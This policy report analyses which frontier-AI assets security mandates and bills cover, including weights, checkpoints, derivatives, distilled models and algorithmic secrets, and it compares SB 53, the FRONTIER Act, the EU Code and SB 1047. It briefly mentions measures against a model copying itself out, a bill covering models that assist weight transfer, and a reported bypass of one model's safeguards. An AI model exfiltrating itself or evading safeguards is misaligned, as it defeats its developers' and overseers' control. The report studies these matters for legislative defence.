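# What AI Security Mandates Should Protect: Weights, Checkpoints, Derivatives, Distilled Models and Algorithmic Secrets

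## What a frontier developer holds and what a security mandate asks

An AI security mandate is a binding duty, written into a law or attached to a licence, to protect specified AI assets from theft, leakage or tampering. It applies to frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable AI models. The protected asset is whatever the mandate requires them to secure. Most mandates name model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Anyone who has all the weights and knows how they fit together has a complete copy of the model.

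Weights are only one product of a long process, though. A thief can also profit from a partly trained copy, a compressed copy, a smaller model trained to imitate the larger one, the code, or a technique that a researcher remembers and takes to a new employer. Whether a mandate covers any of these depends on how its drafters define the protected asset.

### One model from data to deployment

Developers rarely publish the sizes of their leading models, but the weights of a hypothetical trillion-weight model would take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, a common format. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, similarly estimates that frontier models are terabytes in size.

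A developer first builds a training corpus by scraping text from the web, buying more from commercial aggregators, filtering it and deciding how much of each source to include. RAND repeats a rumour that OpenAI used more than 10 terabytes for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. A thief who copied such a corpus would avoid a lot of cleaning, but could have gathered much of the raw text without breaking in. The recipe (sources, filters and proportions) fits in a few pages and is probably worth more to a rival than the corpus itself.

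Engineers write the training code, which defines the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into) and splits the training job across thousands of chips. The code alone doesn't give a thief a working model, but it lets a competitor who already has chips and data skip many of the failed experiments that went into developing it.

Next, in pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across the whole corpus. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. Legislators like it as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before the run begins. Hardware fails often in runs this large, so the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state at that moment. A checkpoint from which training can resume holds the weights, a higher-precision copy of them, and running averages of the corrections to each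 one. Under one widespread recipe, the copy and the averages add about 12 bytes per weight, which brings the invented model's checkpoint to 14 terabytes. A thief can extract the weights and run them, or continue the training. A late checkpoint has most of the finished model's knowledge but few of its guardrails, because the developer has not yet trained it to decline requests.

Post-training turns this text predictor into a product. Developers train it further on worked examples, human ratings and tasks that a program can grade, so that it follows instructions, reasons at length and refuses dangerous requests. The finished weights take up the same space as before but are much more useful. The tasks and grading programs are also assets, because a rival can use them to train a different model.

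Engineers then make other versions of the model. They compress it to cut running costs, for instance by rounding each weight to 4 bits, which usually preserves most of its ability. A fine-tune is a version whose weights have been adjusted by further training, often for one customer or task. An adapter does a similar job with a small set of added weights. Models made from another model's weights are called derivatives, though a statute may define the word more narrowly. Except for adapters, which need their base model, each of these versions works on its own if stolen.

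Distillation is another way to produce a smaller model. The developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of the larger "teacher", without copying the teacher's weights. A student with 8 billion weights fits on a cheap memory stick and runs on a single good graphics card. It can do less than its teacher, but the gap may be small on the few tasks a particular thief cares about. An outsider can also try distillation without breaking in, by paying for access to the teacher and collecting its answers.

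When deploying a model, the developer decides who gets access to which parts of it. A draft statute by Dean W. Ball, a former White House AI adviser, distinguishes four modes: hosted inference, where users send requests to a model on a server; on-device distribution; open-weights release; and open-source release, which adds the code and training data. Hosted inference keeps the weights in-house but puts a copy in every data centre that serves customers. Open-weights release lets anyone download the weights, and RAND notes that securing particular copies then has no value.

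Developers use know-how at every stage. An algorithmic insight is a technique, method or piece of design knowledge that materially improves AI systems. It is an algorithmic secret while the developer keeps it confidential, and many such secrets could be described in a paragraph.

Size matters to a defender because large transfers are easier to notice. Suppose a thief leaks data at 10 megabits per second, which is slow for a data centre. The sizes are calculated or are plausible round numbers for the invented model, except for the 10 terabytes, which is a rumoured figure.

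| Asset | Rough size | Where it usually sits | Time to copy out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint | 14 TB | Training cluster and backups | 130 days |
| Training data | 10 TB | Cloud or data-centre storage | 93 days |
| Finished weights, or a full fine-tune | 2 TB | Inference servers, research storage | 18.5 days |
| Copy compressed to 4 bits | 0.5 TB | Inference servers | 4.6 days |
| Distilled model, 8 billion weights | 16 GB | Inference servers, sometimes users' devices | 3.6 hours |
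| Adapter | 2 GB | Inference servers, customer accounts | 27 minutes |
| Training code, a million lines | 40 MB | Code repository, staff laptops | 32 seconds |
| Algorithmic insight | A page or less | Internal documents, people's memories | No transfer needed |

### Why security policy began with weights

RAND's case for putting weights first rests partly on risk and partly on feasibility.

The risk argument is that someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it and pays only to run it. Weights are the product of spending on compute, data and research. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated in 2024 that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief also needs the architecture, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

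Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, said in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*) that theft also removes the developer's other defences. Nobody monitors a model that runs on the thief's own machines, and the thief can fine-tune away any guardrails added in training.

Someone who steals the weights can run the model at once only if they have enough hardware. Just holding 2 terabytes of weights in memory takes 25 accelerator chips with 80 gigabytes each, and the 4-bit copy takes seven. A government or a company can find 25 such chips in an afternoon, but a criminal group would have to rent them.

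RAND argues that developers can isolate weights in a way they cannot isolate most of their other assets. The files are big, so bulk copying is easier to notice. Staff use the weights constantly, but few need direct access to the numbers. They can work through an interface that takes questions, returns answers and blocks copying.

Nevo's arithmetic on insiders shows how much that is worth. If 50 employees have full read access and the chief executive is 98% sure of each that they would never leak, the chance that none of them does is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, so a leak is more likely than not. This assumes the 50 act independently, which is doubtful if one recruiter is working on several of them. A developer can reduce the risk to weights by cutting the 50 down to a handful, but it can't do the same for architecture, because researchers who look for improvements and engineers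 who tune efficiency have to know it. RAND observes that an engineer can also carry it out of the building in their head. If 500 people know the architecture and each is 99.9% reliable, the same calculation gives a 39% chance of a leak.

RAND explicitly excludes the confidentiality of architecture, training data and source code from its scope, though it calls this confidentiality crucial to overall security. It also excludes tampering and the misuse of legitimate access. Its feasibility argument is a reason to start with weights, but not evidence that losing the other assets would do little harm. RAND's scope was a sensible way to divide research work, but a statute that copied it would leave the same assets and threats outside the law.

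The value of stolen weights depends heavily on who takes them. For a group without a big cluster, the weights are nearly everything worth stealing. A state with its own data centres and engineers already has most of what RAND lists as prerequisites for training, but it may not know how to use them well. Stolen weights also lose value as better models appear. When Rodriguez raised this, Nevo agreed that it matters for competition between countries, though he thought a theft might still give the attacker years of advantage. He thought it didn't matter for misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after a better one comes out a few months later. Stolen know-how can stay useful longer than weights because the thief can build it into later models. RAND addressed know-how separately in a 2026 report on algorithmic insights.

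A developer working on a single model may hold dozens of checkpoints, several compressed versions and many fine-tunes, rather than one file. The smaller files are easier to steal because there is less data to transfer.

### The four parts of a mandate

A security mandate has to settle who is bound, which asset they must protect, to what standard, and against which threat.

New York's RAISE Act, in effect from 1 January 2027, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heavier duties for developers whose group revenue passed $500 million in the previous year, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Those developers must publish a safety framework that covers model-weight security, among other subjects. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill about shutdown powers rather than theft, uses training cost instead of operations. Broadband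 Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would apply to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and, where an operator offers them to others, earned that operator at least $500 million the year before.

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and describes five security levels for defending against them. A mandate could set the standard by requiring a developer to reach a given level, or it could specify the threat by naming a class of attacker and leave the methods to the developer.

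This report focuses on the assets a mandate covers, which drafters can define too narrowly or too broadly. A clause that protects "the weights of a deployed model", for example, is too narrow. A developer could comply fully while last week's checkpoint of the next model sits on a research cluster with a thousand users. Lawyers could argue over whether the clause covers a 4-bit copy of the deployed model. A distilled student has its own weights, so it would be covered only if the developer had deployed it too, and the training code would not be covered at all. Attackers look for the least guarded route, so a strict standard for one asset does little if no standard applies to another that is nearly as good.

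The opposite clause protects "all information material to the development of the model". It covers text scraped from public websites, techniques that other laboratories have published, and much of what the staff know. It arguably also covers the model's answers, which the developer sells. Nobody could follow such a clause fully. In practice a company would either ignore most of it or stop its researchers from talking to one another, and the outside evaluators who check models for danger would probably be among the first to lose access.

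What inspectors can check also limits a mandate. An inspector can ask for a register of every stored set of weights, see who has read access to each, and search the storage systems for copies missing from the register. Asking for a similar register of insights would create a security risk, because the developer would have to write its secrets down in one place, and that list would be a very attractive target for theft. A mandate that protects more than files therefore needs a different kind of duty for insights from the one that suits weights.

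### Where licensing stands in December 2026

A government can impose a security mandate as a condition of a licence. As of 4 December 2026, the United States has no general licensing regime for frontier models.

The federal executive has so far kept to voluntary arrangements, at least on paper. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, tells agencies to build a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement"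 for new models. This limits what agencies can read into the order but leaves Congress free to legislate. The order also sets a policy of protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but it names no asset and puts no security duty on developers.

State law hasn't filled the gap. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier-AI laws, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

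The newest proposal in Congress is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published on 4 December, describes it as a full licensing regime in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. It groups the bill with a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues also think MONITOR would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Compliance is still voluntary under the order's text, but the same newsletter reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

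Two other bills would involve the government before release. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access for a 30-day review, which the agency could extend by another 30 days. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reports that they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is much stricter. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying models, and separate approval to deploy them.

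The stage at which permission is required matters for security because a condition on a model's release takes effect only after its checkpoints have sat on a cluster for months. Requiring permission before development can cover those checkpoints, as can a licence that binds the company instead of the model. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed company licensing in her National AI Charter Act, modelled on the oversight of national banks, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the proposal is still a framework and has not been introduced as a bill.

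Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated a narrower draft bill. It would let the Commerce Department block a model only if it persuaded a federal judge that the model poses a near-term risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

None of these proposals looks close to becoming law. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That is enough to move a bill through committee, but it is four votes short of the 60 that most legislation needs in the Senate and well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a presidential veto.

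## How current laws and bills name what must be secured

Most legal texts that put a security duty on frontier developers name one asset, model weights. They differ in which weights they cover and in whether a developer must meet a standard or only describe what it already does.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026, and Illinois has since enacted SB 315. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how a company can show that it complies. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's cybersecurity requirement also applies to companies that don't sign.

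Two federal bills also have security clauses. Mitt Romney and four co-sponsors introduced the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), usually known as S. 5616, in December 2024. It lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later. Representatives Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and others introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July as H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

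| Text | Asset named | Qualifier | Threshold | Code, data or methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Model weights | "Unreleased" | Over 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning; developer revenue over $500 million | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Wording not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| EU Code, security chapter (adopted) | The model and its physical infrastructure, with detailed measures for parameters | Until the public can download the parameters, or the developer deletes them | Systemic-risk models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Data checked for tampering; no specific secrecy measures for code or methods |
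| S. 5616 (lapsed) | Model weights "and other sensitive information" | None | Over 10²⁶ operations and accessible to US users | Possibly, as "other sensitive information" |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Model weights | "Nonpublic" | Over 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning; developer revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion in 36 months | No |
| FRONTIER Act (revised), MONITOR Act, SAFE AI Act draft | No text found | – | – | – |

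### The California formula

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it approaches a list of subjects, including using cybersecurity practices to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or ...". The clause covers both theft ("transfer") and tampering ("modification"), whether by employees or outsiders. RAND left tampering out of its study.

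The Act defines a model weight as a numerical parameter in a frontier model that is adjusted through training and helps determine how inputs become outputs. This excludes learning rates, which engineers choose, and the architecture, which isn't a number. Because the definition covers only frontier models, it also depends on the compute threshold, so the weights of a model below that threshold are not "model weights" under the Act.

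SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations applies to the combined compute of the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the Act covers the model even though neither stage reaches the threshold alone. Without this rule, a developer could stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages and calling each result a new model.

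The sum is harder to apply when a different company does the fine-tuning. Suppose a bank with revenue well over $500 million downloads an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and fine-tunes it for an afternoon. Read literally, the sum makes the result a new frontier model. The bank can still avoid being a frontier developer under SB 53, because the law defines that term by the computing power that the person has used or intends to use, and the bank used almost none. S. 5616, by contrast, counts anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model as a developer and sets no revenue floor, so a hospital that adapted a covered model to its own records would have had to implement federal cybersecurity standards written for frontier laboratories.

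The FRONTIER Act borrows California's definitions almost word for word, but where SB 53 counts compute from "material modifications", the federal bill counts it from any "substantial modification". It defines that term elsewhere as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as adding a feature. This definition doesn't fit a provision that counts compute, because changing how a model is deployed uses little or no training compute. The sponsors presumably meant further training of any kind.

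The July text has two other signs of haste, both of which a committee would catch. It prints the threshold as "10×26" operations, which is 260. That must be a slip for 10²⁶, the figure in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The definition of a frontier developer also cites a "subsection (l)" in a section whose entries have numbers instead of letters.

The bill lets the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. The Under Secretary must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, but these advances mainly let developers reach a given level of capability with fewer operations. If a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations in 2028 can do what today's covered models do, its weights will be outside the definition, and only Congress could bring them in.

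Trahan's office lists Illinois's SB 315 with SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as "closely related" state statutes, so the Illinois law likely has a clause on weights too. The listing doesn't show whether the legislature wrote "unreleased", "nonpublic" or no adjective.

### What takes a model out of the duty

"Unreleased" sensibly excludes models that anyone can already download. But the term is ambiguous, because people in the industry also say a company has "released" a model when it gives customers access through an API, which lets their software send requests to the model on the developer's servers.

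SB 53 itself uses "release" in that looser sense. Before deploying a new frontier model, a developer must publish a report that gives the model's release date, which for a hosted model is the day customers get access. A developer who wanted a narrow duty could therefore read "unreleased model weights" as the weights of an unreleased model. The duty would then protect a model while it was in the laboratory and lapse just as copies went out to every data centre that serves customers.

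That reading is probably wrong. "Model weight" is a defined term, so "unreleased" should modify the whole term, and an API gives users a model's outputs without releasing its weights. It would also be odd for a legislature to exempt the weights with the most copies in circulation. Still, each company writes its own framework under SB 53, and the reading is arguable enough for a company to rely on it to write a narrower framework.

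The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this problem by protecting "nonpublic" weights. That term plainly covers the weights of a model behind an API. It also covers weights that a developer gives to a cloud company or a government customer under contract, even though a lawyer might call those weights released.

The two adjectives also lead to different results after a leak. If a thief posts the weights online, the California duty arguably continues, because the developer never released them, even though anyone can now download a copy. The federal duty would end, because the weights are now public. If the thief instead sells them privately to two buyers, the weights stay nonpublic and the developer must keep guarding its copies, which seems right. Neither adjective works well for a model shipped in encrypted form on millions of phones. Its owner has released it, and members of the public hold the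 files but can't easily read them.

The EU Code is clearer because it specifies when the duty ends. A signatory must keep its security measures in place until the model's parameters (weights) are publicly available for download or securely deleted, so offering access through an API does not end the duty.

The Code also exempts a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense for misuse, since a criminal has no reason to steal a model when a better one is free. Closed models therefore lose protection as open ones improve, even if the closed models' developers publish nothing. "Inferior" is hard to apply, because a closed model might be worse than an open one at most things but better at virology, and whoever compares them has to decide which of those counts.

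### Describing a practice and meeting a standard

SB 53 lets each developer decide how good its security has to be. If a developer's framework requires staff to get a manager's approval before copying unreleased weights, the developer complies by enforcing that rule, even if managers approve every request. A competitor that promises to withstand foreign intelligence services and then falls short has broken its own framework, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. Developers therefore have a reason to promise little. They can also change their promises later, provided they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

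There is a reasonable case for starting this way, because legislators in 2025 had no settled standard to copy and a bad one could have locked in the wrong defences. Public frameworks also let customers and journalists compare companies. That benefit is smaller for security than for other subjects, because SB 53 lets developers redact information that would endanger their cybersecurity, and the useful details are the most likely to be removed.

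The FRONTIER Act imposes the same duty to publish and follow a framework, and adds outside checks. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary must issue minimum requirements for frameworks on every listed subject, including weight security. Developers must send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they redact, and hire an independent auditor each year to check that they follow their frameworks. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years also need a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their frameworks are adequate. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

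It is hard to predict how much the federal minimum would demand. Trahan's office calls the rulemaking power "narrow". The bill's wording allows a regulation that requires particular controls, but also one that only requires every framework to have a chapter on weight security with certain headings.

S. 5616 would have required the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), working with the NSA and others, to develop or identify cybersecurity standards. Developers would have had to implement them and report on how they had done so, or face penalties of up to $1 million a day. Because the government would have chosen the standards, a developer could not have complied by setting itself weak ones. But the cybersecurity section set no deadline for CISA, though the bill gave officials one year to write its standards for adversarial testing and for vetting chip and cloud customers.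 Until CISA acted, developers would have had no security standard to meet.

The EU Code falls between these. A signatory sets a security goal that specifies which attackers it means to withstand, and these must include insiders and non-state outside groups. It must then meet that goal with the measures in an appendix or with alternatives that achieve the same objectives. The measures include a register of every device and location where the parameters are stored, encryption, background checks on people who could reach the parameters, and isolation to stop a model from copying itself out. A company can set its goal low, as it can in California, but it can't skip the register without substituting an equivalent. The Code is the only text in force confirmed to specify a developer's duties in this much detail.

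### Information other than weights

S. 5616 is the only bill in the table that goes beyond weights. It also covers "other sensitive information" but does not define the phrase, which could include training code, data recipes and algorithmic insights, or equally the developer's network diagrams or its customers' records.

Courts often read a general phrase after a specific one as limited to things of the same kind. Under that rule, the phrase here would cover only things similar to weights, which might include checkpoints and architecture files but exclude a technique that a researcher remembers. The rule works better with a list of several items, though, because one example doesn't show what the kind is. In practice, CISA would have decided what the phrase covered when it wrote the standards. That flexibility is useful in a fast-moving field, but a developer reading the Act when it passed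 would not have known whether to secure its code.

Recital 115 of the EU AI Act, a non-binding explanatory paragraph, mentions securing algorithms, servers and data sets as well as model weights. The binding article covers only the model and its physical infrastructure, and most of the Code's detailed measures concern parameters. The Code does have signatories check training data for signs of tampering, which protects the model from sabotage but doesn't keep the data secret.

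The FRONTIER Act addresses trade secrets in its disclosure rules. The Under Secretary must set up a process for protecting them when assessment reports are submitted, and must leave out of reports to Congress anything that would compromise one. A developer may redact trade secrets from the reports it publishes. It may also bar auditors from taking notes or removing documents, or require them to read documents on the premises. A company could give away its training methods without violating the bill. The bill's audit rules would also let more people see code and methods, since auditors get access to all the materials, records, personnel and systems they reasonably need, and the only safeguards are those the developer chooses to impose.

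### Theft as a reportable incident

The same laws usually require developers to report serious incidents, but the definition of an incident often names a different asset than the security duty does.

Under SB 53, accessing, modifying or exfiltrating a frontier model's weights without authorisation is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a contractor copies the complete weights of an unreleased model onto a drive and sells them abroad, the developer may well have broken its own framework, but it doesn't have to report the theft to the state as an incident unless someone is hurt. This is a bad trigger for reporting because stolen weights may do their damage months later, on machines that nobody monitors.

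Federal drafters have moved away from the state laws' requirement of actual harm. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a Future of Privacy Forum comparison of those laws with the draft Great American AI Act, reports that the draft's definition has no such requirement. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, also omits it. Any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that someone accessed, modified or exfiltrated the weights without authority.

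The bill's security duty and its incident definition still don't match. The duty is to guard "nonpublic" weights against modification or transfer. The incident definition also covers access, and it isn't limited to "nonpublic" weights. An engineer who opens weight files without permission and copies nothing has therefore caused a reportable incident, though the framework need not address such access. A developer might also publish its weights under a licence that excludes military users. If an army downloads them anyway, that is arguably unauthorised access to the weights of a frontier model, and reportable, even though the developer had no duty to secure them. Adding "nonpublic" to the incident definition would fix this second mismatch.

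A separate U.S. House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, uses a wider phrase. The bill covers evidence that model weights have been exfiltrated or materially compromised. It also covers behaviour suggesting that a model is helping to transfer "model weights or related model artifacts" without authority. "Artifacts" could include checkpoints, adapters and perhaps code. Oddly, the bill uses the wider phrase only for transfers that a model appears to be assisting. If a person stole the same artifacts but not the weights, the provision on exfiltration would not apply.

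### The newest bills

Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. No text of the bill has been found, so it is unclear whether its licence requires security and, if so, for which assets. Hashim and colleagues describe a role for independent verification organisations but mention no security condition.

A licensing bill does not necessarily make security a condition of deployment. S. 5616 included a security duty and a power to prohibit deployment, but connected them only loosely. The official reviewing a model had to ensure that the developer complied with all of the Act's requirements, including its cybersecurity standards. But the official could prohibit deployment only after finding that the model posed insufficiently mitigated chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. A developer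 that carelessly stored a model that posed no such risks would have faced fines but most likely still been free to deploy it. To make security a licence condition, a bill has to list poor security among the grounds for refusal.

S. 5616 had another gap that a licensing bill could easily repeat. It covered only models "accessible to users in the United States", and a model in training has no users outside the company. The drafters can't have meant to exclude such models, because the bill also required developers to evaluate covered models before deploying them, but its wording would still have supported excluding them.

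The SAFE AI Act draft, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would apply to models earlier. Hashim and colleagues report that government evaluators inside the companies would test models against government safety standards before both internal and external deployment. Those standards might cover theft of a model, or they might cover only how it behaves in use. Most of the measures would take effect after 18 months.

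The revised FRONTIER Act formally carries Trahan's name but not Obernolte's. It sets no binding federal safety standards, so it is unclear what happened to the July version's minimum requirements for frameworks. It also no longer overrides stronger state laws. The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on several subjects, and Trahan's office named SB 53 as one of its targets. If the revision passed and kept the word "nonpublic", a company in California could have a federal duty covering nonpublic weights and a state duty covering unreleased ones.

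The executive branch runs a review process whose terms it hasn't published. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the process de facto licensing and says it is unclear which models it covers. A developer that hasn't seen the rules can't know which assets to secure under them, and outsiders can't tell whether the rules include any security requirements.

### Export control as a different model

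An export control restricts who may receive an item. It doesn't require the owner to guard the item well, although the threat of penalties gives the owner a reason to. The United States briefly had an export control written specifically for weights.

In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule added ECCN 4E091, an entry covering the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to the list of controlled items. Sending those weights abroad would need a licence, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and close allies.

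The entry excluded models with published weights. It also excluded models made by further training a published one, as long as that training stayed within a limit. Without the second exclusion, a company that downloaded a published model and tuned it slightly would have needed a licence to send the result to its own office overseas. Officials also said they weren't controlling closed models weaker than the best open ones, which is similar to the exemption in the EU Code.

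4E091 defines a protected asset more neatly than most of the statutes do, with a threshold, a test for publication and a rule for derivatives. But it does little to protect that asset. A developer that kept its weights on a poorly guarded server would not have broken an export rule, and if someone stole them, the thief would be the more obvious exporter. The entry was never really tested, because on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it.

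Thirteen months later the department used export powers against a single company. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or transfer "the Mythos or Fable models" to any destination, or to a foreign person anywhere. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, quotes the letter. The letter identifies two product lines by name, whereas 4E091 used a threshold. Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users the same day.

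The word "models" is ambiguous. If it means the weights, Anthropic could have kept them in the United States and continued serving customers abroad. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites export-control experts who told Reuters that companies generally offer AI models through remote access, which the export regulations don't control. The experts doubted that the department had the authority. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the confusion to the fact that the weights stay in the United States while customers all over the world use the model's capabilities.

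According to Anthropic, the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find software vulnerabilities. Someone could do that through an account without access to the weights, so none of the weight-security clauses discussed so far would have stopped them. A mandate to "secure the model" would be as ambiguous as the letter, because a company could read it as a duty to guard files while a regulator read it as a duty to prevent jailbreaks.

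On its face, the order also applied to Anthropic's own staff, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. The partial easing of 26 June supports this reading, since the letter Reddie quotes lifted the licence requirement for Anthropic's foreign employees as well as for listed organisations and their foreign employees. CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies* puts the number of organisations with access at more than 100. The letter uses the term "Covered Models" for the products, which bills usually define by compute or cost.

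The department withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*; The Straits Times, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*). According to Lutnick, Anthropic agreed in return to detect and address "security risks associated with the models", work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. The published terms don't specify whether those risks include theft of the weights.

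## Covered models and derivatives in California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047, the predecessor of SB 53, is the fullest attempt so far to define in a statute which models, and which copies of them, a developer must protect. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and the legislature amended it ten times before passing it at the end of August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. According to the law firm Foley, he raised concerns about which models the bill covered.

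| Version (2024) | Covered model | Fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Over 10²⁶ operations, or similar expected performance | Always a derivative |
| 5 June | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million | A derivative unless tuned with more than 25% of the original compute |
| Late June | Same | A derivative up to 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a new covered model from there |
| Final (August) | Same | As in late June, but both categories also require a cost above $10 million |

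### From a performance test to a price

At its first hearing, in April 2024, the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and models reasonably expected to perform similarly on common benchmarks, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for legislators. The legal blog Inside Global Tech notes that the compute figure matched the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

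The performance test in the 8 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) accounted for better training methods by comparing new models with one trained using more than 10²⁶ operations "in 2024". Because this standard was fixed, the bill would have covered models trained with less compute each year as methods improved. If better methods halved the compute needed to match the 2024 model, for example, the bill would have covered a new model trained with just over 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

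Opponents said the bill would burden startups and academics. The performance test gave them a fair argument, because a tenfold improvement in methods would have extended the bill to models trained with 10²⁵ operations. The test was also awkward to apply, because the duties began before training and developers would have had to predict a model's scores on benchmarks that the bill didn't specify.

The amendments of 5 June removed the performance test and added a cost test. To be covered, a model now had to use more than 10²⁶ operations, and that much computing had to cost over $100 million at average cloud prices. The blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, calls this "The Big Flip", because the definition now joined its two tests with "and" instead of "or". The old definition covered more models as methods improved, while the new one would cover fewer as computing got cheaper.

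When the drafters made this change, the bill still had another way to exempt harmless models. A developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" for a model no more capable than one that plainly lacked hazardous abilities. Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the committee's analysis, quotes the California Chamber of Commerce's complaint that developers had to certify a model before training it but couldn't test it until afterward. Without the exemption, the developer of a model well behind the frontier could avoid the duties only by staying under one of the thresholds, so the dollar figure mattered more than it had when the drafters added it.

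### Who answers for a modified copy

The April text defined a derivative as any modified or unmodified copy of an AI model, or a combination of a model with other software. It excluded only an "entirely independently trained" model. This definition caused two opposing problems.

The definition of a derivative set no limit on how much someone could change a model before it stopped being a derivative. If a company published its weights and another firm trained them further with ten times the original compute, the result would still have been a derivative of the first company's model, and the first company would have had to take precautions against harm from it. thezvi considered this the bill's biggest flaw, since a company that released open weights could have become liable for other people's models.

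Under the June amendments, a model fine-tuned with more than 25% of the original training compute was no longer a derivative. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold was 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, and for a 10²⁷ model it was ten times higher. The EU has since adopted a similar rule, set at one third. A percentage adjusts to the size of the base model, but the fine-tuner has to know how much compute went into the original. The amended bill therefore required developers to give fine-tuners enough information to work this out, though some developers keep that figure secret.

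The percentage also left the status of some fine-tuned models unclear. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations and fine-tuned with another 3 × 10²⁵ was no longer a derivative. The text didn't settle whether the original developer's operations counted towards the new model's total, which determined whether it was a covered model.

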